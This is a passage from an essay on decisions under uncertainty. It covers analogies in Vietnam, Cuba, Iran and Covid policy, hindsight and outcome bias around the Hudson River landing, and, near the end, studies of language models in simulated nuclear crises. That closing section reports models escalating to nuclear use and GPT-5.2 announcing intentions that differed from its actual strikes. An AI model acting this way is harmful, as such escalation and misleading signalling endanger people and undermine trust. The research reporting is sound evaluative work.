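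| Arkhipov | Was on the conning tower with Savitsky | Searchlights blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders until he saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |

In Orlov's account, published in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. In Ketov's version, from a 2012 interview, the danger came afterwards. The National Security Archive (2022) notes that neither man witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Ketov said a signalling officer and his equipment had blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Meanwhile, Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

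Arkhipov was the only one of the three who saw what happened on the tower, but in his only known public statement, a 1997 talk, he did not mention a nuclear order or his own part. His silence is only weak evidence that there was no such order, because he was angry that a newspaper had published the story and had reason to protect the navy's reputation.

In the translated talk *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov describes how close the danger was. The captain's instructions allowed him to use conventional weapons without orders from Moscow if the submarine was attacked. When an aircraft fired its cannon over the submarine, the captain had to judge whether that was an attack. Arkhipov said that the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive after the first burst, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether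 the aircraft had been aiming at it or beside it.

The evidence for a formal veto is therefore poor. There is better evidence that Arkhipov helped Savitsky see that the Americans were not attacking, though it is still mainly second-hand testimony. In Ketov's version, Savitsky was also delayed on the stairs, and without that delay he might have been below before Arkhipov could correct him. Russian documents on the submarines' mission could settle some of these questions, but the government had not declassified them by 2022.

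## Vietnam, Cuba and Covid-19: leaders who reason from an earlier crisis

Political leaders usually have days or weeks to respond to a crisis, but few have faced many similar ones. Fire commanders rarely need to recall one particular fire, but a president deciding about a war may know of only two or three that seem comparable. The president is therefore likely to reason by analogy, inferring that what was true of one earlier event will be true of the present one.

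### Three precedents for Vietnam

By July 1965 the South Vietnamese government was losing its war against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas supported by North Vietnam. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara (1965), gave President Lyndon Johnson three options: withdraw on the best available terms, hold on with about 75,000 American troops, or greatly expand the war while trying to start negotiations. McNamara recommended expansion, and Johnson agreed. By 1968 the United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam. Over 58,000 Americans died in the war, and the South fell in 1975.

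Khong (1992) argues in *Analogies at War* that analogies helped officials reach this decision, not just justify it. In his account, people use an analogy to define the problem, judge what is at stake and find a possible response. They also use it to estimate whether each option would work, whether it would be morally right and what dangers it would bring.

Officials in 1965 drew mainly on three events. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and the Second World War began a year later. In 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea. American-led forces saved the South, but when they advanced towards China's border, China entered the war. In 1954 the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, defeated a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France gave up its colonies in the region.

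| | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | A communist state attacking its neighbour with foreign support | An aggressor testing whether anyone would resist | A local uprising against a foreign army |
| The stakes | The security of other allies | A world war later | Less than the cost of a long war |
| Likely success of sending troops | Good | Good, if they went early | Poor |
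| Main danger | Provoking China | Waiting too long | Rising casualties and falling support at home |

Munich gave officials a reason to intervene, and Korea suggested how to do it, by sending ground troops to South Vietnam and limiting attacks on the North so that China would stay out. Khong considers this the strongest part of his case. A general wish to contain communism could have led Johnson to choose anything from more military advisers to an invasion of the North, but the lessons of Korea favored an option close to the one he chose.

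George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had attacked the comparison with Korea in a long memorandum in October 1964. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he considered four options: continuing as before, taking over the war, bombing the North, and seeking a political settlement. Ball argued that South Korea had been a stable country whose people were willing to fight, and that an army had openly invaded it. The United States had also had United Nations support in Korea, and none of this was true of South Vietnam.

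American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that American officials were right that the major communist powers were behind the Korean War, but that the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. If so, their mistake was to apply an accurate understanding of the Korean War to a different kind of war.

### The meeting of 21 July 1965

The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* records how Johnson and his advisers discussed McNamara's plan. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, saw a similarity to "our indolence at Munich" and thought staying out would make a third world war more likely. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the most senior military officer, replied that constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere.

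Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* describes a strategy of taking the offensive to put enemy battalions out of action. Ball's question mattered a great deal because this strategy works best against an enemy who fights in battalions, as the armies in Korea had. McNamara admitted that nobody knew what tactics the Viet Cong would use against 175,000 Americans.

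Johnson also asked what would stop North Vietnam from matching any new American troops. Wheeler put the chance that the North would send more troops at 50–50, but thought larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. Nobody went on to discuss what the United States would do if both sides kept adding men. North Vietnam did send many more troops over the next three years.

In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned that heavy casualties would start a "well-nigh irreversible process", because the United States could no longer stop without humiliation. He wanted the country to accept a smaller loss while it still had a choice. At the meeting he admitted that this would probably lead to a communist takeover. Johnson worried about breaking the word of three presidents, and Ball replied that failing to defeat guerrillas would do more damage.

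### Reasons or justifications

Many sceptics think leaders choose a policy for other reasons and then look for an analogy to support it. Khong's main reply is that officials also used analogies in private, when they had no public to persuade. But they still had to win over colleagues, and Lodge may have mentioned Munich to do that.

Khong also points out that officials kept using the Korean analogy after Ball criticised it. This does little to show whether the analogy shaped their thinking, because people may also hold on to an analogy when they have already made up their minds.

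It is hard to tell whether the French precedent led Ball to oppose the war. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) reports that he wanted Washington to concentrate on Europe and thought nation-building in poorer countries was an illusion, so he might have opposed the war without any precedent. But he had also worked as a lawyer for French clients during the 1950s and heard a great deal about France's war in Vietnam, so the analogy may have come first.

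The notes of 21 July give Khong only limited support. They do not show anyone citing Korea as proof that American troops could win, though they cover only one day and are not a full transcript. Ball mentioned Korea as a warning, and showed Johnson a chart of how public support had changed as casualties rose there. Fear of Chinese intervention also came up several times, and Khong thinks Korea taught officials that fear. But China bordered North Vietnam and had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, so officials had reason to fear it even without thinking about Korea.

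Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, that he had been convinced a retreat would open the way to a third world war. When he wrote this, he had a failing war to defend. Analogies probably influenced how officials saw the stakes and the risk from China, but the documents cannot show whether Johnson would have chosen differently without those analogies.

### How an analogy comes to mind

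Researchers can separate the effect of an analogy from people's earlier opinions by randomly assigning the analogy each person sees. In Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), political science students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democracy. Some students read irrelevant details that suggested the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read details that suggested Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state.

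The students who read the wartime details recommended stronger intervention but didn't rate the crisis as more similar to the Second World War than the other students did. So an analogy can affect people's judgment without their noticing. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be among officials who debate for weeks and whose colleagues might challenge a superficial comparison.

Psychologists distinguish retrieval, which is remembering an earlier case, from mapping, which is working out which parts of it correspond to the present one. In Dedre Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, a good analogy matches relationships, especially causes and effects, and not just features. Korea and Vietnam shared obvious features, since both were divided Asian countries with a communist north and an American ally in the south. But in Korea, pushing an army back across the border removed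 most of the threat. In South Vietnam, much of the enemy already lived in the countryside, so holding the border would not have been enough.

In later experiments, Gentner and her colleagues found that people mostly remembered earlier stories that shared surface features with a new one, although they could recognise that a story with the same causal structure was a better match. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found that people often miss a structural match. They asked how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue at full strength. About 10% of people thought of sending weak rays from several directions at once. About 30% found this solution after reading about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress by several roads. The share rose to about 75% when the researchers hinted that the story might help.

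Most of these people were students working on unfamiliar material. Kevin Dunbar found that people often produce structurally sound analogies when they choose their own examples. Officials who know several wars well may therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest. But Johnson's advisers were knowledgeable and still disagreed about which war was the right comparison.

### Cuba and the Soviet reply

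In October 1962 American spy planes photographed sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his discussions with his advisers, so historians can hear some of the analogies the group used before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

At first, many advisers favoured a surprise air strike. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wrote in a note that he now knew how Japan's leader had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Ball also objected that Americans did not behave that way. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was false because the president had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such weapons in Cuba.

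The Pearl Harbor analogy was about whether a strike would be right, not whether it would work. It seems to have influenced at least one adviser. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon later said that Robert Kennedy's argument had turned him against a strike without warning. But Robert Kennedy himself had not settled on one lesson. On the day of his note, he also wondered aloud about finding a pretext for military action, and mentioned the battleship *Maine*, whose sinking helped start the 1898 war with Spain.

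On 19 October the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told the president that a blockade would be almost as bad as "the appeasement at Munich". The president was thinking about 1956, when the Soviet Union crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain and France were attacking Egypt. He feared that an American attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union a similar opportunity to take West Berlin. If that happened, he thought he might have no response left except nuclear weapons.

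LeMay did not expect the Soviet Union to retaliate. Kennedy doubted that its leaders could let Americans destroy their missiles and kill many Russians without responding. He had drawn one possible move from the Hungarian analogy, and he used mental simulation to work out the moves that might follow. Johnson and his advisers did much less of this kind of simulation at the meeting of 21 July 1965.

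Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left time to negotiate and did not rule out an attack later. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy had privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Americans underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that these troops had short-range nuclear weapons, or that submarines such as B-59 carried nuclear torpedoes. The good outcome therefore does not show that they predicted Soviet behaviour well. Careful simulation could not have revealed these facts, but Kennedy's plan depended less on knowing them because he avoided an attack and an invasion.

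### Precedents for an unprecedented hostage crisis

On 4 November 1979, Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, supported them. Governments are supposed to protect foreign embassies, so President Jimmy Carter's advisers faced a situation that seemed largely new. *U.S. Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (Lynch, 2002) reviews the book in which David Patrick Houghton asks how people reason about such a problem.

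Houghton first argued in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (1996) that leaders may rely on analogies even in novel situations. During the Iran hostage crisis, Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, remembered two cases in which patience had worked. Chinese communists had released the American consul Angus Ward in 1949 after holding him for about a year, and North Korea had freed the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 after 11 months. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, drew on Israel's 1976 rescue of hostages from Entebbe airport in Uganda.

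The rescue at Entebbe had a similar purpose but very different circumstances. The Israelis could land close to the building where the hostages were, whereas the hostages in Tehran were in a large city hundreds of miles inside a hostile country. Carter first tried negotiation, then ordered a rescue in April 1980. The military abandoned the mission in the desert after helicopters failed, and eight servicemen died when a plane and a helicopter collided. Iran released the last 52 hostages in January 1981, after 444 days.

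The rescue failed mostly for mechanical reasons, so we can't conclude from its failure that reasoning from Entebbe was wrong, or from the hostages' eventual release that Vance was right to be patient. But the differences between Entebbe and Tehran were visible in advance, and the planners had allowed for some of them.

The students also had a precedent in mind. An American-backed coup had restored the shah to power in 1953, and in October 1979 the United States admitted him for medical treatment. Houghton argues in *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) that fear of "another 1953" had an especially strong influence on the students. Middle East Quarterly's *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006) notes that Houghton also considers their radical ideology and the possibility that they wanted to exchange the hostages for the shah. The students could have had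 all these motives at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the 1953 analogy.

Houghton shows that a situation can feel unprecedented while parts of it remain familiar. But Vance was generally more cautious than Brzezinski, so each may have remembered the cases that suited him. Analogies may also matter more in some decisions than in others. According to a review of Hemmer's *Which Lessons Matter?*, they played a somewhat different role in the hostage crisis than in the Reagan-era policy that led to the Iran–Contra affair.

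### An influenza plan for a coronavirus

Sometimes officials build an analogy into a plan years before the crisis. When Covid-19 reached the United Kingdom in early 2020, the government's main pandemic strategy was a 2011 plan for influenza. The plan assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths.

Like influenza, Covid-19 was a respiratory disease that could spread around the world. But it usually took longer to pass from one person to the next, which gave health workers more time to trace contacts. Doctors also had no effective drug for it at first. Officials needed to consider mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, but had no detailed plans for using them on a national scale. In 2016 they had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and found that they needed plans for quarantine and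 contact tracing, but they did not prepare adequately for either.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It accepted that giving influenza priority was reasonable, but said that neglecting other diseases almost entirely was not. It also criticised complicated government structures, weak risk assessment, poor use of scientific advice, and underlying problems in public health and health services.

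The inquiry found that ministers largely abandoned the influenza plan, so this was not plan continuation in the usual sense. The plan's greater harm was that years of work on it had left the government with few prepared alternatives.

In its second report, in November 2025, the inquiry found that all four governments in the UK had acted too late. They had failed to appreciate how serious and urgent the threat was, partly because of misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. The report cited modelling that suggested a lockdown a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That figure estimates how many deaths resulted from the delay. It doesn't measure the effect of planning for influenza, because ministers with a better plan might still have hesitated.

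South Korea also relied on an earlier outbreak. After MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government improved its ability to approve tests quickly and trace contacts, which was very useful in early 2020. The comparison with the UK suggests that choosing a structurally similar precedent can help, although the two countries also differed in their laws, geography and recent public experience of an epidemic.

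### Listing likenesses and differences

The historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy for careless analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Decision makers first write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When an analogy comes to mind, they list how it resembles the present and how it differs. Kritik Bakis' *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* describes this method as an alternative to looking for a perfect match.

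One of Neustadt and May's examples is the American response to swine flu in 1976. After a soldier died, experts noticed that his virus resembled the one thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme after some recipients developed a rare paralysis. At an early meeting, the public health specialist Russell Alexander had asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds. Neustadt and May recommend this question because it helps people decide in advance when they will give up an analogy.

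Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had made a similar comparison in June 1965. His memo, Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous":

| | France, 1953–54 | United States, 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To restore colonial rule | To support a government that had asked for help |
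| Troops, including local allies | 470,000 against 350,000 | 320,000 against up to 194,000 |
| Opinion at home | Deeply divided | 62% approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis |
| Stage of the war | After seven years of fighting | Before either side had committed its full strength |

Bundy compared France at the end of its war in Vietnam to the United States near the beginning of a much larger commitment. This hid Ball's main point, that the Americans might come to resemble the French as the war went on. Bundy's troop figures also left out North Vietnam's regular army of more than 300,000, although he mentioned it in the text. If that army had joined the fighting in full, the United States and its ally would have been outnumbered. A list of differences can therefore make a weak argument look thorough. It would help to have someone who disagrees write a second list, and to ask which differences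 would change the decision.

No experiment seems to have tested Neustadt and May's full method on leaders in a crisis. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. In 2007 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict how people would act in eight real conflicts that the researchers had disguised. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% by chance. Other experts listed analogies, rated how similar each was and noted how it had ended. The researchers turned these answers into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

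This suggests that considering several cases systematically is better than relying on the first one that comes to mind. But the experts were choosing from a short list of possible outcomes and were not running a war, and those with direct experience may have been better forecasters anyway. More than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong.

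## US Airways 1549: judging a decision after the outcome is known

People who judge a past decision usually know how events turned out, which the decision makers did not. President Kennedy's blockade of Cuba looks wise partly because no war followed. The bad outcome in Vietnam is likewise part of the reason President Johnson's expansion of the war there looks foolish.

Judging a decision after the outcome is known is also a problem in much shorter emergencies. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River in New York after geese disabled both its engines. All 155 people on board survived, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, became famous. The main account is the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

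### Three and a half minutes

The Airbus A320 had left LaGuardia Airport about two minutes earlier and was 2,800 feet up when it hit the geese. Sullenberger took over the controls from the first officer 12 seconds later. The voice recorder preserved the options he discussed:

| Time after the bird strike | Option | Sullenberger's response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | Return to LaGuardia | Told the controller he was turning back |
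| 54 seconds | LaGuardia, runway 13 | Said he was unable to, and that they might end up in the Hudson |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | LaGuardia, runway 4 | Doubted that he could reach any runway, and asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| About 2 minutes 15 seconds | Teterboro | Said they couldn't do it and would be in the Hudson |
| About 3 minutes 10 seconds | Anything else | Asked the first officer for ideas, but he had none |

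The aircraft reached the water 3 minutes 32 seconds after the strike.

Airbus had designed its three-page checklist for a double engine failure to be used above 20,000 feet, where its aircraft spend most of their time. Restarting an engine using the flow of air required a speed of 300 knots, but the plane never exceeded 214. The pilots completed about a third of the checklist and did not reach the part about landing on water. None of the A320 operators that the NTSB contacted trained pilots for a double failure at low altitude.

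About ten seconds after the strike, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a step the crew would not have reached by following the checklist in order. The unit kept the aircraft's electricity on and its stall protection working.

Captain Chesley Sullenberger later told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. Teterboro looked too far, but the Hudson was long, wide and smooth enough to land on. He dropped each option when he thought it would fail, much as Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes.

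Sullenberger's decision to land on the Hudson was better than his execution of the landing. He thought he had kept a safe margin above stalling speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was 15 to 19 knots below the recommended minimum for the last 200 feet of the descent. This contributed to a hard landing that damaged the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload.

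The crew was also lucky that rescuers were close by and that the aircraft carried rafts for long flights over water, although this flight did not require them.

### Returning to the airport in a simulator

The NTSB had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. They made 20 attempts to reach a runway, of which the investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions. In the successful attempts, the pilots had turned towards the airport immediately:

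| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 (53%) |

In one attempt to reach LaGuardia, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the damage and decide what to do. The attempt failed, and the NTSB report does not make clear whether it was one of the 15.

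MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that the tests showed Sullenberger could have made it back safely. HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River ditching* reported more carefully that he would barely have made it, and only if he had decided at once, with little or no time to assess the situation.

The pilots in the simulator knew in advance that they would lose both engines. Sullenberger had to find this out during the flight, and 74 seconds after the bird strike he thought the left engine was recovering a little. The simulator runs therefore show what the aircraft could do, but not what a pilot could reasonably have known or decided in time.

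The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival. A single delayed attempt in the simulator is weak evidence of how quickly the chance of reaching a runway disappeared. Attempts with delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds would have shown this much better.

The conclusion is still reasonable, because even the briefed pilots reached LaGuardia in only 7 of 13 attempts (54%). If a failed attempt would have killed everyone on board, the river was the better choice as long as Sullenberger could expect more than 54% of those aboard to survive a landing there. A direct return would also have taken the aircraft over Manhattan and endangered people on the ground. But if most of the passengers had drowned, many people would probably have treated the same eight landings as proof that he had chosen badly.

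### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias makes a known outcome look more foreseeable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, describes the founding experiments on this bias.

In one experiment, 100 students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Twenty who were not told how it ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Another 20 read that the British had won, and gave it an average of 57.2%. The other three groups each read a different, false ending, and also rated that ending as more likely than the students who were told no ending did. Across four stories and several groups of students, learning an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

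Some increase can be justified, because people may learn something about the situation from its outcome. Fischhoff therefore told another 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of people who had not been told.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias again. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists two failed attempts, including a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much broader than these experiments. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on the bias, in fields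 that include medicine, law and accident investigation.

Hindsight bias can make a sensible action look foolish. The first officer on flight 1549 spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines without knowing how badly the geese had damaged them. That time seems wasted to anyone who knows that neither engine recovered. Hindsight bias can also leave people less prepared for the next emergency. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising may underestimate how much the future will surprise them.

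### Outcome bias

Outcome bias means judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out. It differs from hindsight bias because it can occur even when everyone agrees on how likely each outcome was.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

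The same students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers. To avoid this, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). The effect was larger, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. It also appeared among people who said outcomes should not count, though the estimate for that group was less precise.

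Professionals make the same mistake. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthetists reviewed identical care with different outcomes. They rated the care as substandard when the patient was harmed and acceptable when the patient was not.

Outcome bias can also discourage people from raising a justified alarm. Brazel, Maksymov and Schaefer (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that evaluators rewarded audit staff for appropriate scepticism if they discovered an error in the accounts, but penalised them if there was no error. A fire captain who pulls a crew out of a building that then stays standing could be penalised in the same way.

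However, an outcome is sometimes fair evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often does not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad result makes it somewhat more likely that the decision was bad. This is especially true if the decision maker has a reason to hide what she knew. Outcomes also show how likely a choice is to succeed when people make similar decisions many times, but one landing on a river provides very little information about the odds.

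### "Human error" as a judgement made backwards

David Woods and Richard Cook argue in *Perspectives on Human Error* that people often attribute accidents to "human error" by working backwards from the bad outcome. They look for the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently, and stop there. In 1947, for example, investigators blamed pilots for a series of military crashes because the aircraft could fly and other pilots had flown them safely. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied pilots at work and found that they quite often misread instruments or moved the wrong control because of the cockpit's design. Most of these mistakes did no harm, either because the pilots caught them or because nothing else went wrong.

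Woods and Cook call their alternative "local rationality". People use what they know to pursue their goals, but their knowledge and attention are limited and their goals may conflict. On this view, an investigation should treat "human error" as its starting point and find out why the action made sense to the person at the time.

Some decisions are poor even when judged only on the information available at the time. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend because she is late for work may meet no other car. Being late explains her decision, but neither that nor her luck makes it a good one. If investigators accepted every action that made sense to the person at the time, they could never criticise or praise a decision.

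These positions conflict less than they seem to, because explaining a decision and evaluating it are different tasks. Woods and Cook are right that investigators who know the outcome tend to evaluate too soon. But once investigators have established what the person knew at the time, they can still ask whether a competent colleague with the same information and the same few minutes would have advised against the action. By that standard, Sullenberger chose well in landing on the river, and his low speed on the approach was a fault, though an understandable one.

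### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias means drawing conclusions only from the people or cases that survived. Journalists and researchers seek out those who improvised successfully, such as Sullenberger and Haynes. People who improvised just as cleverly and died cannot be interviewed, and those who failed and lived have less reason to talk. The record of near-misses is even more selective. Historians can discuss Petrov's false alarm because it did not lead to a nuclear war, which might have left nobody to record it.

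An invented example shows how this can make a risky strategy look wise. Suppose that 200 crews lose both engines near an airport. Half try to glide back to the runway, and half land on the nearest open ground or water:

| | Glide back | Land nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 100 | 100 |
| Crews that survive | 40 | 90 |
| Crews that survive unhurt | 36 | 45 |
| Share of surviving crews that are unhurt | 90% | 50% |

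Gliding back killed 60 crews, compared with 10 killed landing nearby, and it left fewer crews unhurt overall. But it will seem much better to a researcher who interviews only survivors, because 90% of the survivors who glided back were unhurt, compared with 50% of those who landed nearby. Pilots who glide back because of this finding will die more often than those who land nearby.

Accident inquiries mostly examine decisions that turned out badly, such as those of pilots who flew on into bad weather, while accounts of successes like Flight 1549 leave out the failures. Baron and Hershey note that governments rarely set up commissions to examine decisions that turned out well. Neither kind of record shows how many people tried each strategy.

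### Reducing the distortions

In a simulator, researchers can count everyone who tries a strategy, including those who fail. But to test the decision as well as the aircraft, they must not let participants know what will happen. The NTSB's simulations did not meet this requirement because the pilots were fully briefed. The experiments that staged the same stall with and without a warning met it in the trials without a warning.

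Researchers can also record what people expect, and why, before they know the outcome. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes a study in which 119 people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, the participants tended to overestimate how strongly they had expected the events that happened. Fischhoff and Beyth called this a "knew it all along" attitude.

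Cockpit recorders show that Sullenberger mentioned the Hudson less than a minute after the bird strike, so he did not invent that part of the story later. They also show that he misremembered his speed. Careful interviewers, like those who took fire officers through an incident moment by moment, can reduce such errors, but the officers still know how the fire ended.

When nobody can run an experiment, comparing similar accidents helps. The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same first mistake with very different results, which suggests that the outcome is a poor measure of that mistake, although no two accidents match perfectly.

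Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers can ignore an outcome they already know. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome of an event lowered their average estimate of its probability from 59% to 49% when researchers asked them to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome. That drop was about as large as the usual hindsight bias. But Woods and Cook report that the bias persists even after warnings, and Brazel and colleagues tried and failed to reduce outcome bias among people who evaluate auditors.

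Withholding the outcome is safer. Investigators could give experienced captains the recordings and instrument readings up to the moment of decision, then ask what they would do and how confident they are. For flight 1549, investigators would have to disguise the case well, because almost every airline pilot knows how it ended.

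## Trained AI systems in unfamiliar high-stakes situations

Researchers can put an AI system through the same simulated emergency as often as they like, which they could not do with Captain Sullenberger and his bird strike. Most have tested large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then train further by rewarding some answers over others.

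### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Twelve games had a deadline.

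| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The wins exclude games between two copies of the same model. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of a simulated accident, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one.

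Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. Payne finds this somewhat alarming, but a small concession may be worth nothing in a game that one side has to win. Khrushchev, by contrast, still led the Soviet Union after he gave way over Cuba.

The models predicted each other fairly well until a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 had often threatened stronger action than it took. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, yet still predicted only a threat. This looks like force-fitting, because Gemini kept to the familiar explanation after noting the evidence against it.

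GPT-5.2's change of behaviour could have come from a calculation, since a player about to lose everything risks little by gambling. Payne built deadlines into certain scenarios but did not run the same scenario with and without one, so the deadline's effect is unclear.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a particular country should do. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

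Comparing a single answer with a whole game explains only part of the difference. The games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2% chance on each turn would add up to only about 28% over a whole game. Facing an opponent that retaliates and having a game to win probably made the models more aggressive.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who calculated expected values from the same facts would reach the same answer each time, unless two options were almost equally good. Some of the variation came from the test, because the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that makes a model's output partly random.

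No human experts answered these questions or played Payne's games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did compare human experts with models, using a wargame between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or only state the team's actions. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The two 2026 studies cannot show whether newer models are closer to experts.

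### Patients who do not fit the pattern

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a familiar answer keeps language models from finding a better one, as it did for the chess players who missed a three-move checkmate. It uses 100 medical questions in which the usual response is wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which would normally raise suspicion of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. In response to another, OpenAI's o1 model recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

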